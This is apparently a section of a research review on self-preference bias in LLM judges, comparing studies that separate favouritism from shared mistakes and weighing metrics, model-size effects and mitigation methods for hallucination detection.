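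An invented example with 100 four-option questions shows how this happens. The judge answers 80 correctly. A related model and an unrelated one each answer 70 correctly, including 65 of the judge's 80, so each is wrong on 15 of the 20 questions the judge misses. The related model gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 12 of those 15, and the unrelated model does so on 5, the number expected if it chose at random among the wrong options. A stronger unrelated model answers 90 correctly, including 76 of the judge's 80, and shares 2 of the judge's wrong answers.

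| Model graded | True score | Score from the judge | Inflation | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 80 | 100 | +20 | 20 of 20 |
| Related model | 70 | 77 | +7 | 12 of 30 |
| Unrelated model | 70 | 70 | 0 | 5 of 30 |
| Stronger unrelated model | 90 | 78 | −12 | 2 of 10 |

In the last column, the judge is much more lenient with its own answers than their quality warrants, and somewhat more lenient with those of a related model. But it would accept the same wrong answers from any model, so this leniency doesn't show that it favours answers because they are its own. A difference-in-differences estimate doesn't separate self-preference from shared mistakes, because a neutral judge that can answer correctly will catch the mistakes that the original judge accepts.

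Self-preference and shared mistakes need different fixes. Hiding the author or rewriting the text may reduce favouritism, but neither will help if the judge has the wrong date for a battle. Correcting that error requires a source with the right date or a check by a different judge.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* comes closer to separating the causes by pairing a correct answer with either the judge's own wrong answer or another model's. On questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B put the average probability that the wrong answer was better at 35.5 per cent when the answer was its own and 35.2 per cent when it was another model's. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 62.0 and 42.7 per cent, so confusion about the questions can't explain about 19 points of its preference for its own answers.

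Over 37,448 comparisons, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* finds that this control explains all but 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference. The main comparison doesn't fully remove shared mistakes, because a judge may reject another model's wrong answer simply because it differs from the judge's own wrong answer. An additional analysis used only replacements with the same wrong answer as the judge's and gave consistent results, though with larger standard errors. This suggests that certain models do show some favouritism.

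### When self-preference is earned

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* separates this justified preference from unjustified preference by using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with verifiable answers. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. The judges saw every pair in both orders, to reduce the effect of position.

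The main results cover pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On the maths problems, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86 per cent of the time on the maths problems and 73 per cent of the time on the factual questions.

These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is correct in 90 of 100 such pairs, and it chooses its own answer in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Then 88 of the 96 choices it makes in its own favour are correct, or 92 per cent, yet it accepts 80 per cent of its own mistakes. The 92 per cent matters when choosing a judge to rank models, while the 80 per cent is more relevant to detecting hallucinations.

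The unearned preference was generally stronger in more capable models, most clearly in maths and factual knowledge. This could be favouritism, or the judge could be repeating its own mistake. A judge that has solved a problem incorrectly will probably rate its own reasoning above a correct solution, even if it doesn't recognise the reasoning as its own.

### Subtracting a gold judgement

In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues correct for answer quality by subtracting an independent "gold" judgement. Let δ be the difference in quality between the judge's own answer and its opponent's, and b the judge's bias towards its own. If σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the function that turns a score difference into a probability of winning, their measure is

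DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)],

where E is the average over questions. In practice, it is the share of comparisons that the judge awards to its own answers minus the share that the gold judges award to them.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3 per cent of comparisons, while the gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5 per cent. Qwen's DBG was therefore −2.2 points, meaning that it slightly underrated itself. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0 per cent of comparisons, so without the gold standard Qwen would have seemed to favour itself.

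The gold judges were three other LLMs. On 100 pairs of answers, their combined verdict favoured one model 66 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for human annotators, but the LLMs and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the pairs. The gold standard could easily be off by 2 or 3 points, so DBG scores of that size are too small to establish bias with confidence.

Chen and colleagues found less self-preference in larger models. When they compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG fell from 41.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter model. They suggest that larger models judge quality more accurately.

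Poor judgement alone could explain most of this drop. A model that picks winners at random will give itself half the wins, so if the gold judges give it only 8 per cent, its DBG is 42 points even without favouritism. The formula also makes the same bias look smaller in a strong model. With b = 1, the judge's chance of choosing its own answer rises from 50 to 73 per cent if the two answers are equally good, but only from 95 to 98 per cent if its own is much better (δ = 3).

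### Why studies disagree about model size

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied its control to the same general-helpfulness task, using the answers and gold judgements from *Beyond the Surface*. The middle column below shows the average probability that each Qwen2.5 judge gave to its own answer when the gold judges preferred the other one. The last column shows how much this exceeded the average probability it gave to other models' inferior answers.

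| Parameters | Own inferior answers (%) | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest model's choices were close to chance, whoever had written the answer. The 32-billion-parameter model chose inferior answers much less often, but gave its own inferior answers more than twice the probability it gave to others'. Larger models may therefore judge better but also favour their own answers more. Some of this difference in probability could reflect quality, because a strong model's inferior answers may be only slightly worse than the alternative. Restricting the control to models of similar ability gave similar results, which makes this explanation less likely.

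A formula from the same paper helps to reconcile the other findings. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, U the probability that it chooses its own answer when that answer is worse, and E the probability that it does so when it is better. Then

Bias = (1 − Acc)·U − Acc·(1 − E).

Suppose a small model's answers are better in 20 per cent of comparisons and it judges by coin toss. Its bias is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30. A large model's answers are better in 80 per cent of comparisons, and it chooses its own in 95 per cent of those and in 80 per cent of the rest. Its bias is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. The large model has a lower overall bias, which is what DBG measures, but when its own answer is worse, it still chooses it 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the small model. U is more relevant to hallucination detection because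 the judge has to find errors in text that contains them.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* counts answers as equal in quality if their average scores from two other LLMs differ by no more than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Twenty models answered 100 general questions and then judged pairs of answers in both orders. The measure of bias is

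β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, and ρ₀ is how often it chose a preselected answer in both orders when neither was its own.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent. A model's bias was not clearly related to the quality of its answers. These differences are a good reason to test each judge separately instead of assuming that all LLMs favour themselves.

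The baseline includes each pair of other models' answers both ways round, so it equals half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts. It therefore corrects for inconsistency, but not for a style that most judges like. If every judge preferred LongCat's answers to others with the same score, LongCat would have a high β without treating its own answers specially. Checking this would require comparing LongCat's choices with those of other judges on the same pairs.

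The quality scores are also imperfect. Three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, focusing on difficult cases, and their groupings agreed with the automated method on 79.8 per cent of pairs. So in some of the pairs treated as equal, one answer was probably better than the other.

### Methods for reducing the bias

Asking a judge to reason before judging has had mixed results. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. After controlling for poor judgement, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that reasoning had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in Qwen models. In the study of equal-quality answers, reasoning sometimes increased the bias slightly. The reason may be that reasoning helps a judge correct a slip in a calculation but leads it to repeat an argument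 based on a false belief.

Breaking the decision into parts worked better in the same equal-quality study. Judges chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced β by an average of 31.5 per cent across the four models tested. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9 per cent, so the average reduction for the other three must have been below 20 per cent.

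Chen and colleagues tried to make answers harder to tell apart by having another LLM rewrite both in the same engaging style. The DBG of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that style contributes to the bias, though rewriting may also have narrowed real differences in quality. They also trained two models on the same conversations, and DBG fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for one and from 2.1 to 1.1 for the other. Making judges more alike may reduce their disagreements, but it could also increase the number of mistakes they share.

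*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges. The ratings use Elo, a system from chess in which a model gains or loses points after each comparison, depending on how surprising the result is. The network adjusts each result and how much it counts, partly according to how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer.

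Before the adjustment, judges rated their own answers to 100 new questions between 21 per cent below and 56 per cent above the other judges' average. After it, the range was 15 per cent below to 4 per cent above. The narrower range alone isn't strong evidence of better judgement, because the method trains judges to agree. The rise in the average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is more convincing.

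Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias shared by most judges. The results from Kim and colleagues make this a serious concern for factual errors. If most judges have learned the same wrong date, pulling every judge towards the consensus will make the one with the right date less accurate.

### What carries over to hallucination detection

Only Sharma and colleagues tested a judge's self-preference on hallucinations with human labels. The others studied related tasks, several of them without people.

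| Study | What the judge assessed | Main outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Faithfulness to a passage | Two annotators |
| Ho and colleagues | Correctness of a short answer | Six other LLM judges |
| Kim and colleagues | Match with the judge's own answer | Verified answers |
| *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* | Correctness in maths, facts and code | Verified answers |
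| Chen and colleagues | Helpfulness, translation and truthfulness | Three LLM judges |
| *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* | General quality | Two LLM judges |

The evidence on shared mistakes applies most directly when a judge checks answers from memory. A model that confidently writes a false date has a good chance of accepting that date later. Shared mistakes should matter less when the judge has the source text, because it can use the text to correct a false belief. However, it may still overlook the same passage or misread the same table that led to the original error.

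Findings about style preference are harder to apply to hallucination detection. In most of these studies, the judge chose between two answers, so a pleasant tone or familiar format could decide a close comparison. A judge that marks false spans in a single answer has a narrower task, and eloquence should matter less. Bias scores from pairwise comparisons therefore can't be used to estimate how many more hallucinations a judge will miss in its own text.

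The remedies for self-preference also need adapting to span marking. Rewriting an answer to hide its style changes the character positions, so the human span labels no longer match the text, and it may add or remove errors. Splitting the task by type of error is easier to combine with span marking, but none of these studies tested whether that reduces self-preference.

A direct test could insert the same false statement into passages written by different models, keep the evidence the same, and have human annotators confirm where the error is. If a judge misses the error equally often in every passage, the likely cause is a false belief or an error that is hard to detect. If it misses the error more often in its own passage, favouritism becomes the more likely explanation.
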